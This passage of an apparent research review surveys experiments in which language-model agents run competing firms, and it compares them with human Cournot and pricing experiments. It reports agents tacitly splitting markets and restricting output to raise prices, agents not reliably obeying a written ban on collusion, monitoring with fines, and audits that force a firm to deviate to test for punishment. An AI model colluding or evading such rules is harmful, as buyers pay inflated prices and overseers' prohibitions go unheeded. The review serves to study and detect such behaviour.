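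The tiers can't separate collusion from efficient specialisation, and better thresholds wouldn't fix that. Every run gave each firm a product it could make more cheaply, so both explanations predict a high score. Equal costs would remove the efficiency reason to specialise, but then the score can't be calculated. The formula divides by the CV at the Cournot-Nash outcome, which is 0 when two firms have equal costs because each makes the same amount of both products. Reporting the CSR next to the tier would have been a simple way to show which runs harmed buyers.

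### A written ban

In a second condition, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a notice to each firm's prompt that prohibited coordinating quantities with competitors and limiting output to inflate prices. It also prohibited "specialising on specific products while ceding others to competitors", which fairly describes what the firms had been doing. The notice warned the firms that their decisions might be monitored.

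The notice of the ban did not reliably improve results. The mean tier was 3.0 with the notice and 3.1 without it, and the number of severe runs out of 90 was 40 with it and 45 without. Given the variation between runs, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.4 of a tier to a rise of about 0.2. Grok-4 Fast scored lower with the notice and GPT-5 Mini scored higher, but each comparison has only 15 runs per side, and differences of this size can occur by chance among six pairings.

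In a third condition, a program monitored the firms for features such as specialisation and concentration, and warned, fined or suspended firms that showed them. The mean tier fell to 1.8 and the share of severe cases fell to 5.6 percent. However, the fines targeted the same features that make up the tier, so these drops don't establish that buyers paid less.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably bind agents under pressure to optimise. That may be right, but the notice also directed each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit, given market conditions. An agent with a cost advantage in A, facing a rival that floods the market for B, maximises its profit by making mostly A. The tiers look the same whether the agent read the whole notice and thought it was complying, or noticed the conflict and put profit first.

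This difficulty arises only when the arrangement is unspoken. If a rival proposes a split in writing, an agent under a ban can refuse it. In the silent game nobody can make an offer, so to comply, the agent has to recognise that its own production plan is half of an arrangement, and then make more of a product that earns it less per unit. The notice also prohibited coordinating through announcements, but the firms couldn't make any. The failure of this ban is therefore poor evidence of how a ban would affect agents that can talk.

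Instructions not to collude have had mixed results in price-setting games without messaging. Keppo and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without specifying how, and average prices fell from 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it, close to cost. They ran each condition only five times, but the effect is too large to attribute to noise. It is also strange, because the agents had a long horizon and instructions to maximise profit, yet gave up nearly all of it. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), a warning in the prompt lowered the prices set by DeepSeek-V3.1 but did not eliminate pricing above the competitive level, and changing the firms' payoffs worked better.

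Telling models not to collude can even raise prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) covers the same kind of game with a small DeepSeek model. Instructions to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90, just short of the monopoly price of 1.93, while the firms' profits fell. Adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel pushed the average price above the monopoly price.

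I expect a ban to work best when the agent can tell how to obey it. In a pricing game, the obvious way is to charge less, though the small DeepSeek model evidently didn't do so. In the two-product game, an agent has to decide whether favouring its lower-cost product breaks the ban. Testing the ban with equal costs would help to show whether this ambiguity matters, because an agent would then have no efficiency reason to give up either product.

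### Prompts about efficiency and dominance

In December 2025, two software engineers, Jain and Kiran, published a much smaller version of the silent two-product game, with Gemini as both firms. They left out any mention of collusion and varied the language the prompt used to describe the firm's job.

The firms split the markets completely by round 2 under the prompt that Jain and Kiran call neutral, which set the goal of maximising profit "through efficient decision-making". They specialised only partially by round 5 under the competitive prompt, which told each firm to maximise profit by outperforming the other, with aggressive tactics and a larger market share.

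Jain and Kiran ran each prompt for ten rounds. They mention no repeats, so the comparison may rest on two runs totalling 20 rounds. They also report no costs, prices or statistical test.

Garra's experiment illustrates how little two runs can establish. It repeated Fish and colleagues' comparison of two prompt wordings, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the wording that stressed long-run profit and in 29 percent of runs with the wording that mentioned undercutting. Even with this strong effect of wording, someone who picked one run of each at random would see the expected contrast (the first above the competitive price, the second not) only about 54 percent of the time.

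Jain and Kiran offer three explanations for the difference they saw, if it is real. They suggest that efficiency language makes dividing the market the obvious solution, and that models have learned from business texts to treat specialisation as efficient. Both ideas are plausible. Their third suggestion, that efficiency language allows clearer communication between the agents, is harder to accept because the agents had no channel to communicate through. At most, steadier quantities are easier for a rival to interpret.

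A simpler explanation is that the two prompts set different goals. A firm that wants to outperform its rival cares about the gap between their profits, and any change in that gap helps one firm and hurts the other. Two firms that cared only about the gap would have no reason to collude, because no split could make both better off. The competitive prompt also mentioned profit, so the gap wasn't the only goal, but agents that followed the prompt still had good reason to keep competing for both products. A third prompt that asked only for profit, without mentioning efficiency or dominance, would show whether efficiency language encourages a split or dominance language delays one.

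Other work supports the idea that the stated goal matters. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied agents that exchanged no messages in a resource-sharing game and a single-product quantity game. When the prompt asked for the best payoff in the current round alone, the agents moved to the Nash equilibrium. They tended to cooperate when the prompt covered many rounds and made clear that one side's gain need not be the other's loss, though at least one of the prompts explicitly recommended cooperation.

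The missing cost figures matter most for interpreting the split by round 2. If each firm had a product it could make more cheaply, the agents may just have followed the prompt by producing efficiently. If the costs were equal, the split would be much more surprising, since two copies of the same model would have had to pick different products after a single round.

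## Restricting output in a single market without talking

Two firms selling a single product have nothing to divide, so they can collude silently only by both producing less. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, report that firms run by OpenAI's GPT-4 held back output and raised prices without exchanging any messages. The restraint is clear from their data, but whether it was collusion depends on how a firm would have responded if its rival had started producing more, which they did not test.

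### A market where total revenue never changes

In the two-firm market, the price is 300/Q, where Q is total output. This is a constant-elasticity function (p = AQ^ε, with ε = −1), which means a given percentage change in output always has the same percentage effect on the price. Halving output doubles the price, so buyers spend 300 in total however much the firms make. At the Cournot-Nash outcome, each firm makes 150 units and the price is 1.

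The firms also choose how much to invest in lowering their production costs. A firm's unit cost is 1 if it invests nothing, and falls with the square root of its investment to 0.5 at the maximum of 15. The saving lasts for one period, so the firm chooses again each period. A firm that invests 15 and makes 150 units at the Cournot-Nash outcome earns 60.

Because revenue is fixed, the firms always earn more together by producing less, so there is no joint-profit maximum to compare their output with. If both halve their output, for example, each earns 97.5. Buyers then pay the same 300 for half as many units and lose about 208 in consumer surplus, while the firms together gain 75.

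Three kinds of player can run a firm. A language-model agent is given its own past decisions, costs and profits, along with the market price and total output, but not the formulas that determine the price and its costs. It keeps notes from one period to the next. A Nash player produces its Cournot-Nash output and invests the maximum every period. A best-response player uses the formulas to choose whatever would be most profitable if the other firms repeated their last total output.

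### Which firms cut output

Deshpande and Jacobson ran each market for 300 periods and averaged the last 50. All the firms in the table are GPT-4 agents.

| Firms | Runs | Average price (Cournot-Nash = 1) | Output compared with Cournot-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal firms | 9 | 1.1 to over 1.8 | Lower in total, sometimes by about half |
| Five firms, with 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent of the market | 3 | 1.12 to 1.32 | Lower at the four largest, higher at the smallest |
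| Six firms, with shares from 31.4 down to 4.6 percent | 3 | Up to 1.15 | Lower at the three largest, mostly closer to Cournot-Nash at the rest |

Deshpande and Jacobson write in their abstract that prices rose up to 200 percent above the Nash level, but in their introduction that they reached up to 200 percent of it. The introduction is right. Halving output from the Cournot-Nash level exactly doubles the price, whereas a price 200 percent higher would require cutting output to a third. Prices more than doubled at some points, but the run averages were lower.

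The smallest of the five firms more than doubled its profit, but free-riding in this way takes very little skill. Its margin at the Cournot-Nash outcome is only 0.05 per unit, so a 12 percent price rise more than triples that margin even if the firm does nothing. If the four larger firms all cut output by a fifth, the smallest would earn most by raising its output from 50 units to about 134. By the same calculation, the largest firm would also earn most by expanding a little if its rivals cut back, from 350 units to about 374. The larger firms' restraint is therefore what needs explaining.

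Replacing the largest firm with a best-response player moved prices closer to the Cournot-Nash level, and replacing the two largest brought prices very close to it. In the six-firm market, replacing the largest firm alone was enough to keep average prices within 5 percent of that level.

Language models don't always restrict output in silent quantity games. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) had them play two- and three-firm Cournot games, and output settled around the Cournot-Nash quantities. These games lasted only 10 rounds, which may be too few for restraint to develop, since the price climbed gradually before levelling off in the two-firm run that Deshpande and Jacobson illustrate.

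(Some "oligopoly" experiments don't involve quantities at all. In the one reported by Stanomir, Badiu and Chicu (2026), in *Will Regulation Break the Algorithmic Cartel?*, four models chose between a cooperative and an aggressive option for 1,000 rounds, so it can't show whether firms restrict output.)

### Did GPT-4 just fail to optimise?

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that GPT-4 was able to compete but deliberately restricted its output. It invested close to the optimal amount, and it reached the Cournot-Nash output when its rival was a Nash or best-response player. They also calculate that if best-response players had taken over both firms at any point, output would have returned to the Cournot-Nash level in about three periods.

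The investment decision is weak evidence because it is easy. The prompt states the maximum investment and tells the firm that it invested that much last time. Investing the maximum is also the right choice for any firm that makes at least 60 units, whatever its rival does. Choosing a quantity is much harder because the best quantity depends on the rival's.

GPT-4's record against the other players is better evidence, but there isn't much of it. GPT-4 reached the Cournot-Nash outcome in all three runs against a Nash player and all three against a best-response player. GPT-4o, a newer model, reached it in two out of three runs in each case. The prompt also contained the answer, because it listed the firm's last output as about 150 units at a price of 1. GPT-4 tried various quantities before settling in the run that Deshpande and Jacobson illustrate, so it wasn't merely copying the number, but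 returning to 150 may have been easier than discovering it.

A bigger problem is that both of these rivals barely change their output. The Nash player always makes 150 units. The best-response player would still make 137 if GPT-4 halved its output. Against rivals like these, an agent can find its best quantity by trial and error.

Another GPT-4 agent is harder to learn against because it is experimenting too. If one firm alone cuts its output from 150 to 120, its profit falls from 60 to 58.3, but if both happen to make that cut in the same period, each earns 75. An agent whose profit jumps after a cut might attribute the gain to its own cut and make another. Two such agents could drift into high prices without either intending to cooperate. The agents did see total output, so a careful one could have told the two cases apart, but the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 did.

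The calculation about best-response players describes the market rather than GPT-4, which didn't know the formulas. If both firms are making 75 units, the best reply to 75 is 137, and the best reply to 137 is just under 150, so players who know the formulas return to the Cournot-Nash outcome almost at once.

Plain incompetence is not a good explanation either. The prompt also gave GPT-4 the Cournot-Nash quantity in the runs against itself, yet in all nine runs the firms moved away from it and ended up with higher prices. Random mistakes would have produced some low prices too. Something pushed output down, which could have been collusion or drift.

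Those two explanations predict different responses to a deviation. When both firms are making 75 units, one could raise its output to 137 and earn 110 instead of 97.5. A colluding rival would make that unprofitable by raising its own output afterwards. If the rival went back to 150 units for good, the threat would deter any firm with a discount factor above about 0.26, so even fairly impatient firms could sustain this restraint. Deshpande and Jacobson suggest that the agents relied on either a threat of this kind or implicit trust, but did not test this by forcing a firm to deviate.

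### Forcing a firm to cheat

The audit that Tran and Yu designed does force a deviation. They applied it to a pricing game and a trading game, and the agents in the runs described here could not send messages. It works as follows:

1. They copy a running market, including every agent's history and notes, and make one agent in the copy deviate for a single period. The deviation is either the most profitable one available or a more visible one, such as a 10 percent price cut.
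2. Both versions continue for several periods with the same random seeds, so that the deviation should be the only thing that makes them differ. (On the researchers' own servers, two undisturbed copies agreed in at least 94 percent of model calls. Through OpenAI's interface they agreed in less than half, which makes those results noisier.)
3. They measure how far the rival's behaviour differs between the two versions. If both firms charge 1.81, the deviator drops to 1.63 and the rival then drops to 1.63 as well, the rival has matched the cut in full, a response of 1.
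4. They compare that response with what a firm would do if it cared only about current profit. In the pricing game, such a firm follows a cut by roughly 0.3 to 0.4, so a small response is not punishment. They also check whether the deviation paid.

Tran and Yu also ran agents that had no reason to collude, such as agents told that only the current period counts. And they changed the units of the market, for example by multiplying all prices by 10. Real collusion should persist after this change, while an agent that follows a fixed rule will look much more or much less collusive.

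An audit's failure to find punishment is meaningful only if the audit can detect punishment when it occurs. As a positive control, Tran and Yu told agents running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to hold the monopoly price and respond to any price cut by charging the competitive price for a period. The audit measured a response of 1.72, and the deviation lost money. The audit also detected punishment, with a response of 1.3, in Q-learners, simple programs that keep a table of how profitable each price has been. Earlier researchers had found that Q-learners punish price cuts.

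The control failed in one case, when traders could see only the total of all orders, including random trades. The agents told to punish kept reacting to the noise from those trades and barely responded to the real deviation.

### Low output without punishment

The trading game is the most relevant here because it has the same structure as a quantity game. Two traders learn an asset's value, v, and each decides how much to order. The price rises in proportion to total orders, so a trader that orders q when total orders are Q earns (v − λQ) × q on average, where λ measures how strongly orders move the price. A Cournot firm with no production costs and linear demand has the same profit function. Trading less is equivalent to restricting output, although the loss falls on whoever takes the other side of the trades. Two colluding traders earn 9/8 of the Nash profit and need a discount factor of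 at least 0.53 to sustain collusion, as under the equal quota in the equal-cost example.

No language model punished its rival in this game unless instructed to. The rival's response was significantly above zero in 2 of 140 tests, about as many as chance would produce, and in none of the 24 tests where the traders could see each other's orders. This offers limited reassurance, because the prompted traders earned no more than the Nash profit on average and so had no collusive profit to protect.

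Even without talking, some models ordered quantities that looked like a cartel's. With one rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano ordered about half of what it ordered alone, which was less than the amount that would maximize joint profit. It ordered the same amount with two rivals, so it seems to have halved its order whenever it had any rivals. No one enforced these lower orders. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, played the Nash equilibrium almost exactly.

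Firms can also reach the collusive quantity by accident through ordinary reasoning. In the example where both firms have costs of 50, a firm that expects its rival to produce the monopoly output of 50 units maximises its own profit by producing 25, which is its share of the quota. If both firms make this mistaken guess, they reach the joint-profit maximum in one round without intending to cooperate. Tran and Yu prove the same result for two traders.

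Training can also produce cartel profits without a cartel. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was trained against copies of itself by reinforcement learning, which makes decisions more likely when they earn more. It learned to order a quantity equal to the asset's value. In one market this earned 1.15 times the Nash profit, about as much as a cartel would. But when one copy deviated, its rival did not respond, and the model traded the same amount when it had no rival. In a market with less background trading, the same rule was far more competitive than Nash.

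The Q-learners that punished deviations in the pricing game did not punish them in the trading game, where they still got 86 percent of the way from competition to a cartel. Large orders sometimes did badly by chance, and the learners then abandoned them for good. A deviation would have paid 23 percent of a period's Nash profit. GPT-4 could have drifted towards low output similarly, by giving up on high quantities after periods when its rival also happened to produce a lot.

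In the pricing game, Qwen3-0.6B's response to price cuts depended on its training partner. It learned to charge high prices both when it trained against a rival that copied its last price and when it trained against one that kept undercutting it. Paired with copies of themselves, the two versions could earn the same profits, about 1.5 times the Nash level, and could not have been told apart by their prices. The version trained against the copying rival never responded to a price cut, so undercutting it was profitable. The version trained against the undercutting rival matched cuts in full, which made a 10 percent cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

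In the pricing game, only one of nine prompted agents, GPT-5.2, punished a rival's price cut, matching a 10 percent cut almost exactly. When its instructions said that only the current period counted, it responded little more than a firm maximising current profit would. Its willingness to punish didn't guarantee high prices, as it settled at cartel-like prices in only 2 of 8 runs. Other models wrote about price wars in their notes but never started one.

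### What a punishment test would look for in a quantity game

These results make drift a more plausible explanation for GPT-4's restraint but don't establish it, because Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4 and tested GPT-5.2 only on prices. The deviations in their tests also lasted only one period, so the tests might have missed a firm that punishes only repeated cheating.

Punishment would be hard to identify in the GPT-4 market because a firm's best reply can rise with its rival's output. If both firms are making 75 units and the experimenter forces one up to 137, the other's best reply rises from 137 to about 150. Even a firm that only maximised current profit might therefore add about 13 units, and only a larger increase would be a sign of punishment. The test is easier to interpret with a straight demand line, because the best reply to higher output is then to produce less.

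Yao and colleagues ran such a test in their silent single-product game with linear demand. Two Gemini agents started at the Cournot-Nash output of 5 units each and by round 5 had both cut output to 3.75, the joint-profit maximum. The experimenters then made one agent produce 5.625 units, its most profitable deviation. The other raised its output to 5, although about 4.69 would have earned it slightly more. It returned to 3.75 after the experimenters cut the deviator's output to 2.5.

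This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, and it is the most direct evidence of silent enforcement in a quantity game. But 5 units is also the competitive output, so the agent may just have stopped cooperating. A more serious concern is that the prompt may have asked for punishment. The cooperative prompt that Yao and colleagues print, for their resource-sharing game, tells agents to punish a rival that exploits them. If the quantity game used similar wording, the result is closer to a positive control than to evidence that agents punish unprompted.

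They also found that in groups of more than two, agents cooperated when they could see each other's quantities and behaved erratically when they could see only the total. In the five- and six-firm GPT-4 markets, firms saw only the total, and prices rose anyway. A firm could see that output had gone up but not which firm had raised it, so it could not have singled out a cheat for punishment.

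## Chat in the quantity game, with people and with language models

Firms that can talk don't have to guess their rivals' intentions from market totals. Economists have measured how much this helps by having people play the same Cournot game with and without a chat window. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for language models, so the human experiments are the best guide to how chat would affect the models' play.

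### Two, four and six firms

Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, put 180 people into markets of two, four or six firms that all sold the same product. The price was 100 minus the total quantity produced, and each unit cost 1 to make. Players could not communicate in half of the markets, while in the other half they could type anything to one another except who they were, for a minute in the first round and 30 seconds in each later one. The games lasted 24 rounds, but players knew only that there would be at least 20, with a five-in-six chance of another round after each one from the 20th on.

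The table gives averages per firm. The CSRs follow from the average quantities, so they are approximate.

| Firms | Output at Cournot-Nash | Output, silent | Output, chat | Output at joint-profit maximum | Profit, silent | Profit, chat | CSR, silent | CSR, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.0 | 28.9 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 1,131 | 1,214 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 386 | 596 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
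| 6 | 14.1 | 14.9 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 164 | 382 | 1.12 | 0.41 |

With chat, firms produced close to the quantity that maximizes joint profit, whatever their number. Without chat, pairs cut output about halfway from the Cournot-Nash level to that quantity, groups of four stayed near the Cournot-Nash level, and groups of six slightly exceeded it. Without chat, pairs came within one unit of the joint-profit quantity in 23 percent of rounds, and groups of four or six never did. With chat, pairs did so in 63 percent of rounds, groups of four in 67 percent and groups of six in 49 percent.

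Talking raised the firms' combined profit by 168 a round with two firms, 841 with four and 1,308 with six. The gains differ mostly because of what the firms earn without talking. The most they can earn together is about 2,450 a round, however many there are, but larger groups overproduce more when they compete. At the Cournot-Nash outcome, two firms earn 2,178 between them, four earn 1,568 and six earn 1,200. A larger group therefore has more to gain by colluding, although going from four firms to six adds less than going from two to four. Pairs also gain less from talking because they already collude a little without it.

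Fonseca and colleagues use this result to explain why economists find it hard to predict which industries will form cartels. When there are only a few firms, they can collude silently more easily, so they have less reason to risk an illegal conversation.

The silent groups of four and six had reason to cooperate, and in theory they could have colluded as well as the groups that chatted. Sustaining the joint-profit maximum with a grim trigger requires a discount factor of 0.61 with four firms and 0.67 with six, and the chance of another round never fell below 0.83 before the game ended. But the silent groups lacked a way to settle on a quantity, which seems from the chat logs to be largely what people used messages for. The number 25 was especially common in the chats of pairs, 12 in groups of four and 8 in groups of six. These are the joint-profit quantities in round numbers.

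Players in groups of six also referred to individuals by their on-screen letters more often, perhaps to tell off someone who had produced too much. Only three of the 24 groups with chat averaged more than 10 percent above the joint-profit quantity. All three had six firms, and their players often wrote "please".

There is also some sign of enforcement. In pairs, with or without chat, a firm produced about 0.23 units more for every extra unit its rival had made in the previous round. A firm that expected its rival to repeat its output and cared only about current profit would have produced half a unit less for each extra unit. In groups of four, the upward response appeared only with chat, and in groups of six it didn't appear at all. But the experiment didn't force any firm to deviate, and Fonseca and colleagues warn that their estimate may be too high because they didn't record what players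 expected their rivals to do.

These results may not carry over to firms that set prices. In an earlier experiment by Fonseca and Normann, talk became less effective as the number of price-setting firms grew. When one of those firms undercut the agreed price, the others sold nothing that round. In a Cournot market, when one firm overproduces, its partners earn lower profits but still make some sales.

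### Dividing markets after a single chat

Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, ran the experiment with people that is closest to the two-product game. Three firms could each sell in three markets. The price in each market was 74 − Q, where Q was the total quantity sold there, and every firm had a unit cost of 2. At the Cournot-Nash outcome, each firm sells 18 units in each market at a price of 20 and earns 972 a round. At the joint-profit maximum, the price is 38 and each firm earns 1,296, whether it sells 36 units in one market or 12 units in each of the three.

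Because costs were equal, firms could not use them to decide who should take which market, so the experimenters provided a cue by matching each firm to a market by colour. For the first five rounds, firms could sell only in the market of their own colour. All three markets were then open to everyone for 15 more rounds. Some groups could chat once, for three minutes, between rounds 10 and 11. The experimenters also varied whether firms saw every rival's sales in each market after each round or only the total.

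| Average price in the last ten rounds | No chat | One chat |
|---|---|---|
| Firms see total sales only | 21.8 | 33.8 |
| Firms see each rival's sales | 23.7 | 34.1 |

A single conversation raised prices most of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. Seeing rivals' actual sales had a much smaller effect. It made no detectable difference among groups that chatted, and the small price rise among silent groups with three markets could be chance. In a second version with four markets, silent groups restricted output significantly more when they saw each rival's sales. Together, the two versions give weak evidence that this information helps silent firms restrict output.

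In theory, the effect could go either way. George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel needs to see who is cheating. In this game, a firm that knows who invaded its market can retaliate in the invader's home market and leave the third firm alone. But Byford and Gans pointed out that targeted retaliation also punishes the invader less. The invader ends up sharing two markets with its victim and earns 1,152 a round, compared with 972 if all three firms go back to competing everywhere. Firms keeping to their home markets may not have needed the extra detail anyway, since any sale in a firm's market that it didn't make is a breach.

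The chat also changed how firms colluded. Before it, prices were above the competitive level in all the home markets about 40 percent of the time, nearly always because several firms were limiting their output in the same markets. Firms very rarely divided the markets among themselves, despite the colours and the five rounds of practice. In the chat, 53 percent of the groups agreed to keep to their home markets, and about 17 percent agreed on quotas. Most of these groups kept to their agreements. Theory suggests this pattern for firms with equal costs.

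The conversations were short and businesslike. Freitag and colleagues print one in which a player suggests that everyone supply 12 units in every market. Another replies that they could each supply 36 in their home market, which "is easier", and all three have agreed by the thirteenth line. Among groups that first proposed quotas and reached a deal, 23 percent switched to dividing the markets, but no group that first proposed dividing the markets ended up with quotas. About nine groups in ten asked questions, while only about one in ten made anything like a threat, and the coders rarely agreed on which messages were threats.

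Roughly a third of the groups that chatted never reached an agreement, and their prices rose only slightly. Reaching an agreement seems to matter more than chatting. However, the experimenters couldn't assign groups to agree, so players who were inclined to cooperate might have limited their output even without an agreement.

Everyone knew that round 20 was the last, so by backward induction no deal should have held. In the version with three markets, output nevertheless stayed low until the last two rounds, without further chat. In theory, quotas should also be easier to sustain than market division in this game, because they need a discount factor of only 0.57, compared with 0.67. But profits fell by about 7 a round after a deal to divide the markets and 14 after a deal on quotas. That difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that quotas last longer. When three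 firms had the same chat before competing in a single market, where there were no territories to divide, they agreed mostly on quotas and drifted back towards competition by the end.

### Which messages raise prices

Two further experiments looked at what the messages have to say. In both, people set prices instead of quantities.

Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2022), in *How Communication Makes the Difference between a Cartel and Tacit Collusion*, had groups of three firms chat for a minute before each round from the second onward. The competitive price was 3, and a price of 9 gave the highest joint profit. In 23 markets the firms could fix prices freely. In another 50, an extra participant played a competition authority that could read the chat and fine the firms.

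An algorithm grouped words that tended to occur together into 25 topics and estimated each topic's share of each market's chat. The researchers classed two topics as explicit because the number 9 was among their ten most typical words. They classed three others as indirect because "higher" or "price" was prominent in them. The indirect topics included vague appeals to go higher and excuses for charging more, such as better quality.

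The risk of fines cut the explicit share of the chat from 32 to 9 percent and raised the indirect share from 4 to 10 percent. The average price was 8.84 without fines and 6.64 with them. The difference was clearest at the start of the chat, between the first and second rounds, when the average price rose from 6.29 to 8.46 in the markets without fines but stayed at 6.03 in the markets with them.

Among the markets with fines, those with more explicit talk than the median had an average price of 7.01, compared with 6.27 for the rest. Markets with more indirect talk had prices about 0.8 lower, whether explicit talk was high or low. This doesn't show that hints push prices down, because the groups chose how to talk, and players may well keep hinting when nobody responds. Every market also had a chat window, so the experiment can't compare hinting with silence. Andres and colleagues suggest that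 hints may have helped the firms by stopping prices from sliding towards 3, as they tend to do when firms can't communicate.

Most of the effect of the fines probably didn't come from changes in wording. Andres and colleagues attribute about a sixth of the fall in prices to the loss of explicit talk, and that estimate is compatible with zero.

Andres and Bruttel (2024), in *Communicating Cartel Intentions*, tested whether a firm's refusal to talk undoes the effect of talking. They ran 151 markets with two firms each, in which the firm with the lower price made all the sales and buyers would pay at most 10. After ten rounds without communication, each firm said whether it wanted to chat. In some markets the chat window opened only if both firms had said yes, and in others it opened regardless of their answers. Only some firms saw their rival's answer.

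When the window opened although at least one firm had declined, the average price afterwards was 7.28 if the firms didn't know about the refusal and 5.24 if they did. The lower price is no better for them than the 5.5 to 5.8 in markets where the window stayed shut. Firms knew from the start whether their answers would be visible, which could have affected who declined, but both firms said yes in about a fifth of the markets either way.

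Again, only explicit talk had a detectable effect on prices. It raised the average price by about 1.7 points more than other conversations did. This effect may disappear when a pair sees that one of its members has declined, although the groups compared are very small. Five pairs that discussed prices explicitly after seeing the refusal averaged 4.97, while seven that did so without seeing it averaged 9.14.

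Andres and Bruttel connect this to European competition law, under which a firm can escape liability by publicly distancing itself from an agreement. Their firms, however, declined to talk before anyone had proposed anything. A firm that objects after hearing a plan might have more influence than these firms did, or less.

I expect hints to work even less well for dividing products than for raising prices. A rival can at least infer from "Let's aim higher" which way to move its price, but no similar hint shows two firms with equal costs which of them should give up product A.

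### Language models with a message channel

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have let language models chat while setting quantities in a Cournot market or dividing products between them, so there are no rates of agreement or breach to report. Models that set prices do make explicit deals when they can talk, as in *Shall We Team Up* (2024), but the human results give reason not to assume that the quantity game works the same way.

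The closest case is a version of the trading game that Tran and Yu used for their audit, where ordering less is equivalent to restricting output. They let each of the two traders send a message of up to 30 words with every order. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, each played against a copy of itself in 40 sessions of 200 periods.

Excluding periods when the asset was worth nothing, about four in five of Qwen3-8B's messages proposed acting together. But more than half proposed trading more, and only 10 to 24 percent proposed trading less, as a cartel would. A typical message read "V is positive. Let's buy in coordination to maximize profit," where V is the asset's value. Two traders who followed that advice would push the price up against themselves. Both models traded more aggressively than at the Nash equilibrium.

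The timing of the messages also made coordination harder. Each trader saw its rival's message one period late, when the asset already had a new value, so a proposal to buy now was out of date when it arrived. Only a standing arrangement, such as both traders always ordering less, could have worked despite the delay. People in the Cournot experiments, by contrast, could ask a question and get an answer before choosing.

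When Tran and Yu forced one trader to deviate, the other did not respond significantly, and the deviation was profitable. None of the messages they examined threatened a rival for trading more than agreed. Mistral-7B seldom proposed cooperation and sometimes taunted its rival. These results are little evidence of what stronger models would do with a proper conversation, but they show that counting words such as "coordinate" can badly overstate collusion.

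Other evidence suggests that talk can help language models divide a limited supply. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes a non-market game in which two agents each claim part of that supply. Under competitive conditions, the agents avoided claiming too much in 22 percent of rounds without talk and 70 percent with it. They reached the best joint result in 7.5 percent of rounds without talk and 33 percent with it. The silent agents always faced copies of themselves, so the comparison may not be perfectly even. These results show that messages can solve a coordination problem, which is only part of what a cartel needs.

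### What a Cournot chat experiment would need

Lin and colleagues' two-product game would be a good starting point because a version without chat already exists. A useful experiment would compare the game with and without chat under both cost settings, since the two settings test different things.

With costs of 40 and 50, silent firms already specialise, so chat has little room to increase market division. If they still overproduce, chat could help them cut output to 60 units each, which would lower the CSR. When both costs are 50, they give no hint about how to divide the market, so chat should make the largest difference to the HHI. The experimenters would have to shuffle the names and order of the firms and products, because "Firm 1" and "Product A" could otherwise serve as a hint, much as the colours might have for people.

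The agents should be able to exchange several messages before they choose quantities, so that one can propose a deal and the other can accept it. The experimenters could then count how many runs produce a proposal and how many an acceptance, how often both agents comply in the next round, and how long it takes for one to sell in the other's market. A sale in a market that nobody had agreed to leave shouldn't count as a breach.

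Forcing a firm to deviate would show what sustains an agreement. With both costs at 50 and the products fully divided between the firms, the experimenters could copy a run and make one firm sell 25 units of its partner's product. The partner's most profitable reply would be 37.5 units, so clearly higher output would suggest punishment. Repeating the test with the chat closed after the agreement would show whether the firms need to keep talking to enforce it or whether one conversation is enough, as it largely was for Freitag and colleagues' players.

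Varying the number of firms in a single market would also be worthwhile. Silent groups of four or six people restricted output little or not at all, whereas the GPT-4 firms that Deshpande and Jacobson studied raised prices somewhat even in groups of five and six. If that difference holds in the same market, talking would add less for language models than for people. In *Bertrand_AI*, Jun Yeong Lee (2026) reran a human price-setting experiment with language models at six frequencies of communication, a design that such a comparison could follow.

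Language models also allow a test that is impossible with people. The experimenters could rewind a run to just before a firm reads a message, replace a clear proposal with a vague one or an acceptance with a refusal, and let the firm choose again. In the human experiments, the groups that spoke explicitly may have been keener to collude in the first place. Changing a single message in otherwise identical copies of a run would separate the effect of the words from the sender's inclinations.

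## Language-model sellers that talk before setting prices

Researchers have tested the same language models in the same price-setting market with and without a conversation before each decision, a comparison nobody has yet published for Cournot markets. In the first of these experiments, two GPT-4 firms charged about halfway between the competitive price and the cartel price when silent, and almost the cartel price when they could talk. But when two researchers at Brazil's competition authority repeated the experiment with other models, the firms that talked mostly charged less than the silent ones.

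### Undercutting instead of overproducing

In Bertrand competition, each firm chooses a price and sells as much as buyers want at that price. If the products are identical, a firm that undercuts a cartel by a cent takes the whole market, so cheating can pay more immediately and do more damage than exceeding a Cournot quota. The punishment is also harsher, because price competition between identical products leaves almost no profit.

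The GPT-4 experiment and its Brazilian repeat use a milder version, in which each firm sells its own product and keeps some buyers even when its rival charges less. At prices p₁ and p₂, Firm 1 sells 1,400 − 200p₁ + 100p₂ units, which cost 2 each to make. Firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. The rest of the table follows from these figures.

| Prices | Units sold | Profit | Consumer surplus |
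|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 (competition) | 800 each | 3,200 each | 6,400 |
| 7 and 7 | 700 each | 3,500 each | 4,900 |
| 8 and 8 (cartel) | 600 each | 3,600 each | 3,600 |
| 6.50 and 8 (one firm undercuts) | 900 and 450 | 4,050 and 2,700 | 4,725 |

A firm that undercuts the cartel gains 450 for one round, then loses 400 in every later round if both firms return to competing. Keeping the price at 8 therefore requires a discount factor of at least 0.53, the same threshold as for the equal quota in the earlier Cournot example, so the incentive to cheat is no stronger here than in a quantity game.

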